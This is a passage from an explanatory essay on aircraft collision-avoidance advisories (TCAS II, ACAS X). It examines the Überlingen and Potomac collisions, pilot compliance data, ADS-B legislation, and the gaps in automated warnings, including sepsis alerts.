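On 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller meant to tell Japan Airlines Flight 958 to descend but told Flight 907 instead. TCAS II then issued a climb RA to Flight 907 and a descend RA to Flight 958. The crew of Flight 907 followed the controller's instruction and kept descending, while the crew of Flight 958 followed their RA and also descended. The two wide-bodied aircraft narrowly missed each other, and Flight 907's last-moment evasive manoeuvre injured passengers and crew.

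Seventeen months later, the same kind of conflict killed 71 people over Überlingen in southern Germany. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M was taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a DHL Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. The two aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, controlled by a centre in Zurich.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace. He repeatedly had to leave the radar screen he was using for the Tupolev and the Boeing to handle a late Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen on a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his display and the main telephone line, and the backup line had a programming error. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose display showed the conflict, called three times but couldn't get through. In the Boeing, the copilot had just handed over the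 controls and gone to the lavatory.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TA | TA | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 38 | Instructor in the right-hand seat orders the descent | | |
| 36 | RA: climb. The copilot points this out, but the crew keeps descending | RA: descend. The captain disconnects the autopilot and descends | |
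| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction |
| 25 | Crew acknowledges the instruction | | |
| 22 | | RA: increase descent | |
| 19 | | | Tells the Tupolev that the traffic is at two o'clock and 36,000 feet |
| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent by radio | Is busy with the Airbus at the other screen |
| 8 | RA: increase climb | | |
| 5 | Copilot again points out the climb RA | | |
| 0 | Hits the Boeing's tail at 34,890 feet | | |

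Nobody had all the facts. The controller had no indication of either RA, so he didn't know that TCAS II had instructed the Boeing to descend. Its crew reported the descent 23 seconds after the RA, while he was busy at the other screen. The Boeing's captain had no reason to expect that the Tupolev's crew would ignore an RA. TCAS II had no data on the controller's instructions, and it strengthened both RAs without reversing either.

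The Tupolev's crew knew they had two contradictory instructions. When the copilot first objected, he was told that the controller "is guiding us down". But the crew couldn't know that the Boeing had an RA to descend, or that the controller didn't know about their own RA. In his last message, the controller also told them the traffic was on their right, although it was on their left and already descending. The man who read the display correctly had no assigned duties on the flight. It was also unclear who was in command, because the airline's documents named the commander in the left-hand seat, while the national authority's rules indicated that it was the instructor.

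Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if the other had not existed. If the Boeing had had no TCAS II and had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller would still have failed seriously by acting too late to guarantee the required separation, but nobody need have died. The aircraft would also have missed each other if the Tupolev's crew had climbed. They collided because the controller and TCAS II each gave reasonable instructions without exchanging information, and each crew trusted a different source.

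### What the rules and manuals required then

ICAO had already answered the Tupolev crew's question in writing. In 1997, it circulated training objectives under which a pilot who receives an RA and a conflicting instruction from a controller should follow the RA. But this was the twelfth item in a list of training criteria, and Annex 2 mentioned RAs without ranking them against a controller's instructions. Controllers had a rule not to interfere with an aircraft that was following an RA, but it applied only after the pilot had reported the manoeuvre, and at Überlingen that report came 13 seconds before the collision.

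National rules varied more. In *Follow the RA!*, Tremaud (2003) compared them for Airbus. Some states required crews to get the controller's approval before following an RA, or gave the controller's instructions priority. French guidance, by contrast, let pilots refuse a controller's instruction in order to follow an RA.

The two crews had learnt from manuals that conflicted in the same way. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. Readers could take this to mean that the controller always came first, but the guide also stressed following an RA even when it contradicted the controller's instruction. DHL's manual drew on FAA guidance that the investigators considered clear and unambiguous.

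The German investigators named the Tupolev crew's descent against the RA and the controller's late reaction as immediate causes. They also concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learnt. The underlying causes they listed included incomplete and partly contradictory rules, and managers who accepted that one controller would work alone at night while a colleague rested. Judging the crew therefore also means judging the people who wrote their manual. Courts later had to deal with both events.

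The report on the near-collision in Japan recommended stronger wording on pilots' duty to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. It is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. On 30 August, ICAO asked its member states to make sure that national documents and airline manuals stressed this duty. According to Tremaud, ICAO proposed amendments in October to its international rules so that states would apply them consistently.

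IATA and EUROCONTROL now state explicitly that an RA takes precedence over any instruction or clearance from a controller. EU-OPS, the European airline rules reproduced in SKYbrary's *ACAS Regulation and Procedures*, required pilots to start the manoeuvre immediately and in the direction shown, even against a controller's instruction. The rules also forbade pilots from ever manoeuvring in the opposite direction.

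### Who is responsible for separation during an RA

A TA does not change anyone's responsibilities, so the controller remains responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Under the ICAO procedures that SKYbrary quotes, once an aircraft departs from its clearance to comply with an RA, or a pilot reports an RA, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others directly affected by its manoeuvre. The controller must still separate all other aircraft. Once the pilot has reported a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

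The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that the aircraft has resumed its clearance. If the crew instead reports that the aircraft is returning to its clearance, the controller must acknowledge the report and issue a different clearance, and becomes responsible once the crew acknowledges it. Both procedures require the crew and controller to speak to each other, so each knows who is responsible.

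At the start of an RA, a controller can stop being responsible for an aircraft without knowing it, because the aircraft's departure from its clearance is enough to end that responsibility. The Boeing at Überlingen had been descending for about 20 seconds when its crew reported the RA. During such a gap, the controller is no longer responsible for the result but still has authority in practice, since crews are used to doing what controllers tell them. The version of the rule that Tremaud quoted in 2003 mentioned only the departure. The pilot's report now also ends the controller's responsibility, which helps if the pilot has time to make it.

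It is also unclear who takes over responsibility, since TCAS II cannot. Under Annex 2, the pilot in command remains responsible for averting a collision. The FAA's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013), guidance for airlines, adds that a crew that does not respond to an RA "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". This could suggest that a crew that does respond has no such responsibility. A European supplement to ICAO's procedures, which Tremaud also quotes, is no clearer. It states that ACAS does not alter the responsibilities of pilots and controllers, and then describes when the controller's responsibility for separation ends.

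The most sensible reading is that the pilot always has a duty to avoid a collision and normally fulfils it by obeying the RA. A crew that obeys has fulfilled this duty even if a collision follows, while a crew that declines has to find another way to stay clear and be able to justify the choice afterwards. On this reading, the FAA's sentence describes who has to justify a decision, not a transfer of responsibility from the machine back to the pilot.

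Like the captain in the invented diversion, a pilot with an RA lacks the decisive fact, in this case the instruction the other aircraft's crew has received from its TCAS. That captain had a free choice, but the rule takes away most of the choice from a pilot with an RA. It can do so because the two TCAS units have the information the pilot lacks.

### Whether an RA is still advice

TCAS II is at level 4 on the ten-level scale, because it suggests one action and a person carries it out. The word "advisory" is accurate in that the pilot moves the controls, though it fits less well when the autopilot flies the RA, as it can on some Airbus aircraft. In terms of who decides, however, an RA is closer to an order with exceptions.

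The main exception to the duty to follow a resolution advisory is when doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority, especially below 2,500 feet. These hazards can kill the occupants whatever the other aircraft does, so it makes sense for the crew to deal with them first.

American guidance makes a further exception for a crew that can see the aircraft that caused the RA and is certain of staying clear of it. The FAA cautions that the other aircraft may be following an RA too, that the crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and that a crew can misjudge an encounter by eye. The exception is hard to reconcile with the stricter position of RASG-PA, a regional safety group for the Americas. Its *Use of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2024) gives an RA priority over visual contact because nobody can guarantee that the aircraft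 in sight is the one TCAS detected.

A crew with a valid reason not to follow a resolution advisory (RA) may still only keep its existing vertical speed or choose another that does not go against the RA. ICAO's training material also requires the airline to specify in advance when a crew need not comply, so that the decision is not "left to the discretion of a crew". The pilot still has to recognise whether an exception applies, usually within five seconds.

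One argument for keeping the word "advisory" is that it reminds crews that TCAS II can be wrong. IATA and EUROCONTROL acknowledge that the system can even cause a near-collision in some combinations of events, and a pilot who treated every RA as an absolute command might pull up into a stall. But people feel free to set advice aside when someone with more authority tells them something else, and the Tupolev's manual described TCAS as helping the crew to plan "an advice" for a vertical manoeuvre. A name like "avoidance command" would fit the present rules better, provided that training still covered the exceptions.

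### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow RAs less often than the rules suggest, though how much less depends on how compliance is defined. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses 12 months of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. TCAS II sends ground radar a message when it issues an RA, so the sample did not depend on pilots' reports. The data contained 1,256 first RAs in 1,084 encounters. Both aircraft received an RA in only 172 of those encounters, so coordinated pairs like the one at Überlingen are a minority.

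The study covered the 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, and used two definitions of compliance. Method A counts pilots as compliant if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, within a tolerance, eight seconds after the RA. This is strict, because a model pilot in level flight needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, as in the worked encounter, and passes only because of the tolerance. A model pilot who is descending when a climb RA is issued will fail. Method B instead counts pilots as compliant if they achieved what was possible in the time, given a five-second reaction and an acceleration of 0.25 g.

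| Type of RA | Number (Method A) | Followed, Method A | Opposite, Method A | Followed, Method B | Opposite, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off, upward sense (usually while descending) | 353 | 42% | 41% | 69% | 0% |
| Level off, downward sense (usually while climbing) | 406 | 44% | 43% | 62% | 0% |
| All assessed | 1,032 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 1% |

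All figures are for eight seconds after the RA. The Method A total includes three RAs to maintain vertical speed, and the Method B figures for levelling off come from smaller samples of 282 and 342. Another 144 RAs, which only set limits on vertical speed, could not be assessed from radar.

Pilots appear to fly the wrong way in 34 per cent of responses under Method A, but in 1 per cent under Method B. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute when its crew gets an RA to level off, and eight seconds later it has slowed to 800 feet a minute. Method A counts the response as opposite because the aircraft is still descending. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, published by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), repeated the 34 per cent figure as the proportion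 of RAs in which pilots "manoeuvred in the opposite direction". That gives the wrong impression of what most of those pilots did, and Michalski and Drozdowski themselves think Method A may overcount opposite responses.

The low rate of correct responses to climb and descend RAs is harder to explain away. It was about a third at best under either method, and allowing more time to respond did not raise it much. Under Method B, 41 per cent of crews with a climb RA had responded too weakly after eight seconds and 24 per cent had not responded measurably. Climb and descend RAs are the ones most like those at Überlingen. Pilots also failed to respond correctly to more than half of the RAs that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, though there were few of these.

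Pilots complied poorly with climb and descend RAs at high altitude as well as at low altitude. A common explanation for the low-altitude cases is that pilots can see the other aircraft, but this is less likely to explain the high-altitude cases, where the other aircraft is harder to see in time. The radar data cannot show what the pilots were thinking. RASG-PA reports reasons that include a suspected equipment fault, a misunderstanding of the RA, and a decision to put the controller's instructions first, which is the mistake ICAO set out to eliminate in 2002. The FAA adds that crews may hesitate because they fear scrutiny for leaving their clearance.

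About two-thirds of the RAs in the European sample required the crew to level off, and many of these pilots may have had a reason for responding slowly. Such RAs typically occur when one aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. TCAS II does not take clearances into account, so it calculates that the first aircraft may continue and collide with the second. The pilot knows that the aircraft is about to level off, and may wait until it does. To that pilot, the RA looks like a nuisance alert, one that follows the system's logic correctly but needs no action. The pilot is usually right, but crews sometimes overshoot an assigned altitude, and a crew about to do so may be just as confident. To prevent these RAs, IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend slowing the climb or descent to 1,500 feet a minute or less over the last 1,000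 feet.

Other measurements of compliance are much higher. In French data on reported events, cited by Tremaud, pilots followed 92 per cent of RAs correctly. Pilots who file a report are probably more likely to have complied, so this figure is less informative than the radar data. The simulator study *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 per cent of an RA's duration but complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. A slow reaction at the start prevents a run from counting as fully compliant but barely changes the average. Training improved compliance in that study, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

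The effect of poor compliance on safety is also uncertain. In close encounters with a resolution advisory (RA) to descend, the average vertical gap was 407 feet when pilots followed the RA (four encounters) and 60 feet when they flew the opposite way (two encounters). For one type of level-off RA, the gap was larger when pilots had not followed it. The samples are too small to show how many collisions better responses would prevent.

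Pilots' departures from the standard response are large enough to cast doubt on it as a description of real crews. IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and call pilots' responses the biggest single influence on its performance. One problem is that pilots get little practice with real resolution advisories (RAs). Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted one RA for roughly every 6,600 flight hours, so an airline pilot could go years without one and must then respond correctly within five seconds.

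Some crews cannot receive an RA. In two weeks of European data covering about 122,000 flights, 0.6 per cent reported a mode that gives only TAs, which Michalski and Drozdowski think was mostly by mistake. TCAS II was not operating on another 1.4 per cent. On these flights the duty to obey an RA has no effect, and the other aircraft in an encounter has to do all the avoiding.

### What ACAS X changes

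TCAS II alerts pilots according to rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as the 35-second threshold. ACAS Xa, the member of the newer ACAS X family intended to replace TCAS II on airliners, uses a table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance. Engineers first build a statistical model of how aircraft move during encounters, then assign a penalty to each outcome, very high for a collision and lower for outcomes such as unnecessary alerts. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of an encounter to find the best choice at each earlier moment. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and selects the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

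A fixed threshold treats every encounter that crosses it the same way. The table can account for the likelihood of a collision, so it might delay an alert when the other aircraft will probably pass safely, or issue one earlier when waiting would leave too few options. The quality of these choices depends on the model. If the model assumed that crews always responded within five seconds, the table would suit crews who respond faster than many in the European data did.

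Pilots will notice little of this. ACAS Xa uses the same antennas and displays as TCAS II, gives the same range of RAs with small changes to the spoken wording, and can coordinate with aircraft that still use TCAS II. Standards bodies finished its specifications in 2018, but RASG-PA still described it as a future system in November 2024. Pilots have the same duty to obey RAs, and IATA and EUROCONTROL's criteria for judging compliance are unchanged.

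An ACAS Xa resolution advisory (RA) may come at a different moment, or be of a different type, than an experienced pilot expects. An engineer can explain a TCAS II alert by pointing to the threshold the aircraft crossed, whereas an ACAS Xa alert results from weighing many possible futures against one another. Crews will find it harder to judge whether such an RA makes sense, although the rules already leave them little room to act on that judgement.

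## What advisory systems do not know

The duty to obey a resolution advisory (RA) helps only if the crew receives one. On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. TCAS II had given the airliner's crew a traffic advisory (TA) about 20 seconds earlier, but no RA followed. A conflict alert had gone off in the control tower 26 seconds before the impact. Both warnings were correct, but neither the systems that issued them nor the people who heard them had all the relevant information.

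Context can be missing in at least five ways:

- Facts not sensed: no sensor, message or database entry brings the fact to the system. The closed cardiac unit in the invented diversion is an example.
- Facts not modelled: the data may exist, but the system's calculation makes no use of them.
- Other people's intentions and agreements: TCAS II, for instance, has no data on the altitude at which a controller has told a climbing aircraft to level off.
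- False or stale input: the system calculates correctly from wrong numbers.
- Excluded situations: the designers deliberately switched the advice off, usually because it would be wrong too often.

An intention is also a fact the system does not sense. It has a separate entry because no sensor can detect a plan before someone acts on it, and because the operator has often helped make the plan.

The danger of a gap in the system's information depends on whether the operator already has the missing fact, can get it in time, and knows the system lacks it. An operator who believes the advice already covers a fact has no reason to look for it.

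### The collision over the Potomac

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The airliner was PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet arriving from Wichita. Its crew had planned to land on runway 1, the airport's longest. The controller asked them to land on runway 33 instead to make room for departures, which meant flying out to the east and turning back across the Potomac.

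The helicopter, a Black Hawk with the call sign PAT25, was flying south along the river on a published helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Its pilot was taking her annual test with night-vision goggles, and an instructor beside her handled the radio. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal path to runway 33, and the gap would be smaller farther out over the water.

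One controller was handling helicopters and airliners on two radio frequencies. All the crews could hear him, but the helicopter crews and airliner crews could not hear each other.

| Seconds before the collision | Event | What someone did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | Controller tells the helicopter about a CRJ "circling" to runway 33. The instructor reports it in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves | Interference removes the word "circling" in the helicopter |
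| 26 | Conflict alert begins in the tower | Neither crew has been told of a conflict |
| 20 | Controller asks the helicopter whether it has the CRJ in sight. At about the same time, the airliner's crew gets a TA | The TA's spoken message does not include the helicopter's position |
| 17 | Controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ | Someone in the helicopter presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks the words "pass behind" |
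| 15 | Instructor again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation | The airliner's crew cannot hear the instructor |
| 6 | Instructor asks the pilot to move left, guessing that this is why the controller called | The instructor does not know that the airliner is about to cross their path |
| 1 | Airliner's crew sees the helicopter and pulls up | The helicopter's crew is still unaware of the danger |

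### An agreement based on a mistake

In visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft agrees to stay clear of it. The controller does not have to keep the two a set distance apart, and FAA guidance sets no minimum distance. This moves traffic quickly, but it relies on the pilot looking at the right aircraft.

The NTSB concludes that the instructor had not positively identified the CRJ and likely picked out the wrong airliner. When the controller first mentioned the CRJ, it was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airliners lined up in the dark to the south. Through night-vision goggles, all five would have looked like points of light near the horizon. Investigators who later tried the same task found it hard to tell which was closest to the bridge the controller had named, but the instructor answered almost immediately.

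His answer also fitted local habits. By November 2024, helicopter pilots and controllers were treating the exchange as a formality that kept traffic moving. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. That month, auditors had heard controllers tell arriving airliners that helicopter pilots had them in sight before the pilots had reported it.

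Neither warning system had any data on the agreement. According to the NTSB, the tower's conflict alert uses where aircraft are and where they appear to be heading. TCAS II does not account for the smaller distances that are normal under visual separation, so it often produces alerts that crews regard as unnecessary. The controller knew about the agreement because he had approved it.

Knowledge of this kind is the usual reason for leaving the decision to a person. A controller who knows that two crews can see each other can disregard an alert that would otherwise cause a needless turn. Here, what the controller believed was false. It gave him a reason to think that someone was already dealing with the conflict, which made a correct warning look less urgent than it was. He told investigators that he had expected the helicopter to stay clear of the airliner and cross behind it.

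### The tower's conflict alert

A conflict alert reaches the controller as a sound, a flashing "CA" beside each aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list. Three algorithms can trigger it. One detects aircraft on converging straight paths, another detects manoeuvres that could lead to a conflict, and the third detects aircraft that are already close together. The controller gets the same alert whichever algorithm triggered it, and has to work out from the display how serious it is.

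Controllers at the airport said they often heard these alerts, including for aircraft already flying away from each other. The alert was audible in 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision, though some of them picked up the same continuing alert. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes contained five separate alerts.

Controllers elsewhere have the same experience. Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007), whose work the NTSB summarises, examined 607 conflict alerts at 22 air traffic facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of the alerts in airport areas, and no operational error followed. When controllers did act, it was usually before the alert went off. The NTSB gives an estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. On that estimate, controllers need to respond to fewer than 20 in every 100 alerts, and ignoring an alert is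 usually harmless.

The controller was also busy covering two positions, one for airliners and one for helicopters, which the tower often combined. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters. He spent 60 per cent of the last two minutes talking or listening on the radio. Ten to fifteen minutes earlier, when he had ten aircraft, he had felt "a little overwhelmed" and considered asking for a second controller, but a helicopter left the area and he carried on. Enough staff were on duty to split the positions.

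Even so, he responded to the alert within about six seconds, once he had finished an exchange with a medical helicopter 16 miles away. That was quick compared with an experiment by Crutchfield and colleagues (2021), in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events.

The controller spoke up promptly, but what he said was less useful. He asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the CRJ in sight, a question they could answer only by repeating their earlier mistake. FAA procedures called for him to issue a safety alert to both aircraft, giving the position of the traffic and, if possible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend "immediately". The NTSB believes that with such an alert, either crew could have avoided the collision. It also says he may not have issued one because asking a short question takes less mental effort than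 working out a position and a manoeuvre for an aircraft.

Two other people in the tower might have helped. The assistant controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor, who had been in that position for more than two hours, did not remember hearing the alert.

The NTSB recommends that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict. An FAA manager told the investigators that the software could use a different colour or sound for each of the three algorithms. That would show the controller why an alert had gone off, but not directly how dangerous the situation was. An alert that also took account of the time left and the distance between the aircraft would help more. A more urgent alert might have prompted the controller to give an instruction instead of asking a question, but the controller had noticed this one, so it is hard to say how much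 difference the change would have made.

### A TA that could not become an RA

The airliner's crew heard "traffic, traffic" at 448 feet above the ground, while turning to line up with the runway. The helicopter was about one nautical mile away. At a higher altitude, a resolution advisory (RA) would probably have followed as the two aircraft converged. But the system does not issue RAs below about 1,000 feet, or 900 feet for a descending aircraft, and the airliner was already lower than that.

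The limit was meant to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers set it, TCAS II could not tell whether another aircraft was in the air or on the ground, so arriving crews got RAs about aircraft waiting beside the runway to take off. Modern transponders transmit that information, which weakens the reason for the limit, but nobody lowered it, and the collision happened below it.

With only a TA, the crew could only look for the helicopter, and they first had to find it on a cockpit display to know where to look. They said nothing about the TA, and the NTSB thinks it unlikely that they made a focused search. Two pilots who flew the same approach in a simulator, with gentler winds, both rated the workload intolerable, and one said he had "very little spare capacity".

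It isn't known whether the crew remembered that the system could not issue an RA at their altitude. PSA's manual gave the 900-foot limit, but when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about it, only one answered correctly. At 10,000 feet, a crew that gets a TA with no RA after it can infer that the other aircraft is probably not a serious threat. A crew at 448 feet would hear the same thing but could not infer this, because no RA can follow at that height.

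The helicopter had no built-in traffic warning system. Its two pilots had tablets with an app that could show nearby aircraft, and a simulation indicates that the app would have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But pilots strapped the tablets to their thighs and seldom looked at them when flying low over the river. Their helmets were not connected to the tablets, so they could not have heard the alert over the noise of the helicopter.

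The crew's altitude readings were also inaccurate. Barometric altimeters measure height from air pressure, and the rules allow them a certain error. The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how large these errors could be, and as a result the crew flew above the route's 200-foot maximum. The collision happened at about 278 feet. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed had also assumed that staying below the maximum would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that.

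### What earlier warning could have changed

Most of the public argument since then has been about Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its satellite-derived position and velocity every second. An aircraft with ADS-B In can receive these messages and show the crew where other aircraft are and which way they are going. TCAS II is too imprecise to show direction, so pilots have to watch another aircraft's symbol for a while to see which way it is moving.

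The airliner, a CRJ700, had no ADS-B In, and no certified product was available for that model. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out because someone had misconfigured its transponder during installation. The NTSB concludes that the lack of transmissions did not contribute to the accident, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the airliner could not have received the messages. Ground stations can also relay radar positions to aircraft that have ADS-B In.

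The investigators simulated several kinds of equipment in the circumstances of the accident.

| Equipment | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, as fitted to the airliner | TA 19 seconds before the collision, no RA |
| ACAS Xa in the airliner | TA about 8 seconds earlier, still no RA |
| ADS-B In with spoken alerts in the airliner | Alerts at 59 and 35 seconds, giving the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height |
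| ACAS Xa in the airliner, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near-collision falls by more than 90 per cent |
| ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters still in development, in the helicopter | Risk of a near-collision falls by more than 50 per cent |

In AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, summed up the case for ADS-B In as "One minute versus 19 seconds" and said the difference could have saved 67 lives. It could have, but the comparison leaves out what the crew would have had to do in the extra 40 seconds. After a first alert of "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", they would still have had to find a dark helicopter against the lights of the city while flying a demanding approach. The FAA also tells pilots not to leave their clearance based on an ADS-B traffic display. The crew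 might have asked the controller about the helicopter or broken off the landing, since a minute is long enough for either.

The simulation with a lower RA limit is stronger evidence, because a crew can follow an RA without seeing the other aircraft. The crew still has to respond, though, and pilots in the European radar data often responded to climb and descend RAs too weakly or too late. More RAs close to the ground would also mean more false alarms when the crew is busy. The NTSB therefore asks the FAA to evaluate a lower limit first and to require it only if it proves safe.

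The board made 50 recommendations. Besides ADS-B In and the newer collision avoidance systems, it wants TAs to include the traffic's position, approach charts to show helicopter routes, and radios to warn when one transmission has blocked another. A blocked-transmission warning would have alerted the controller to a problem with the transmission of his instruction to pass behind the CRJ.

### The ADS-B In legislation

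The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the board that existing ADS-B requirements were adequate. Congress then considered two competing bills on the issue.

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would have required any aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031, and would have narrowed the exceptions that let military aircraft stop transmitting. The Pentagon withdrew its support, and in February 2026 the bill failed in the House of Representatives by one vote. In April, the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10, as AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* reports.

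The ALERT Act is broader but less direct. AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week* describes a series of instructions to the FAA to write rules on traffic displays, ACAS Xa and Xr, controller training and helicopter routes. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said anyone who claimed an early version fully addressed the board's recommendations was "flat-out wrong". She accepted a revised text in March, but the pilots' union did not.

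One dispute was over whether a portable receiver and a tablet should count as ADS-B In. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* lists this equipment among the bill's alternative means of compliance. Portable equipment is much cheaper for owners of small aircraft. But the Black Hawk's crew had portable equipment, and it would have helped only if they could hear it. The union wants airliners to have displays and sound alerts built into the cockpit.

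On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle that aircraft with ADS-B Out must also carry ADS-B In. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported the next day that the requirements for military aircraft were still under negotiation, which left open how the agreement would apply to the Army, whose helicopter was in the collision. The agreement was not yet law, but Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee, said he wanted the bill passed before the end of the year.

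### False signals, advisory glidepaths and sepsis alerts

In March 2025, a few weeks after the collision, airline crews near the same airport received RAs although no aircraft was threatening them. Cruz told a Senate hearing that the government had been testing counter-drone equipment and that it had interfered with the signals TCAS uses. A crew in this position has almost no way of recognising the error, because failing to see another aircraft proves little and the rules forbid pilots to wait and see. Obeying is still right, because an unnecessary climb is usually much less harmful than a collision. The people running the test, rather than the pilots, were in a position to prevent the false RAs.

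Pilots can know in advance that an advisory glidepath may not be clear of obstacles below the minimum altitude. On some approaches, the official procedure guides the pilot left and right but sets only minimum heights for the descent. Many GPS receivers calculate a smooth path down to the runway anyway and display it on the same instrument as an approved one. The receiver's calculation ignores obstacles, and the procedure's designers have checked for them only down to the minimum altitude. Below that, the needle can stay centred while the aircraft flies towards a tree or a hill. In daylight the pilot can look out and see the obstacle. On a dark night over unlit ground the pilot cannot, and the best protection is to remember that a centred needle does not mean the path is clear below the minimum.

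Hospital alerts for sepsis have a gap that is harder to notice. The software uses a patient's record to estimate the likelihood of sepsis and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. Its developers build it from the records of particular hospitals, so it may be less accurate at a hospital that has different patients or orders tests at different times. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical record systems, on patients at a Michigan hospital. The model missed most of the patients who developed sepsis and performed considerably worse than Epic had reported. Epic has since revised the model, so the result applies to the older version.

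A doctor can examine a patient and learn facts that the model lacks. But even a careful doctor cannot tell from a few alerts how often the model is wrong in that hospital. To find out, the hospital has to compare the model's output with what happened to thousands of patients.

### Which gaps the operator can fill

The three questions give different answers for different gaps, even within the Washington collision.

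| Kind of gap | What the operator needed to know | Had the fact? | Could get it in time? | Knew it was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensed | Controller: the helicopter's crew had not heard "pass behind" | No | Yes, by asking them to repeat the instruction | No |
| Not modelled | Controller: how serious this conflict alert was | Not at first | Partly, from the radar display | Yes |
| Intentions and agreements | Controller: whether the instructor was watching the right aircraft | No, but believed he did | Only by describing where the airliner was | No |
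| False input | Helicopter's crew: their true height | No | Possibly, by cross-checking the instruments | Probably not |
| Excluded situation | Airliner's crew: how urgent the threat was, with no RA to indicate it | No | Hardly, at night and with 19 seconds left | Perhaps not |

Operators are best placed to find out what people intend, because they can usually ask. Radar can't show what a pilot plans to do, but a controller can find out in a few seconds. The answer has to include something that can be checked, though. A mistaken pilot can still say "traffic in sight", whereas "the one low on our left, crossing the river" would have exposed the mistake. The instructor's reply to "pass behind" also didn't mention passing behind, which a controller handling fewer aircraft might have noticed.

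Operators can also manage a gap caused by the limits of the system's calculation if they know about it beforehand. The pilot following an advisory glidepath and the controller hearing a conflict alert can both learn what the system leaves out. But general knowledge of the gap is not enough if the system does not show when the gap matters. Controllers knew that most conflict alerts needed no action, and knowing this made it harder to pick out the one that did.

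Neither the system nor the operator can detect a problem when both depend on the same bad data, when a message fails without any sign of failure, or when a situation the system doesn't cover looks like a safe one. Making the operator responsible doesn't help in these cases, because the operator has nothing to act on. Somebody else has to supply the missing information or redesign the system so that the operator can tell when it is unable to advise.

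Before the mid-air collision in Washington, the FAA was the organisation best able to identify the risk. Its radar data for 2018 to early 2025 contained 348 occasions when helicopters on the two river routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. Nobody had searched the data for such encounters, and the airline had no access to the data. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first, along with its failure to review the route and the available data, before anything the controllers or crews did on the night of the collision.

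## Whether people catch wrong advice

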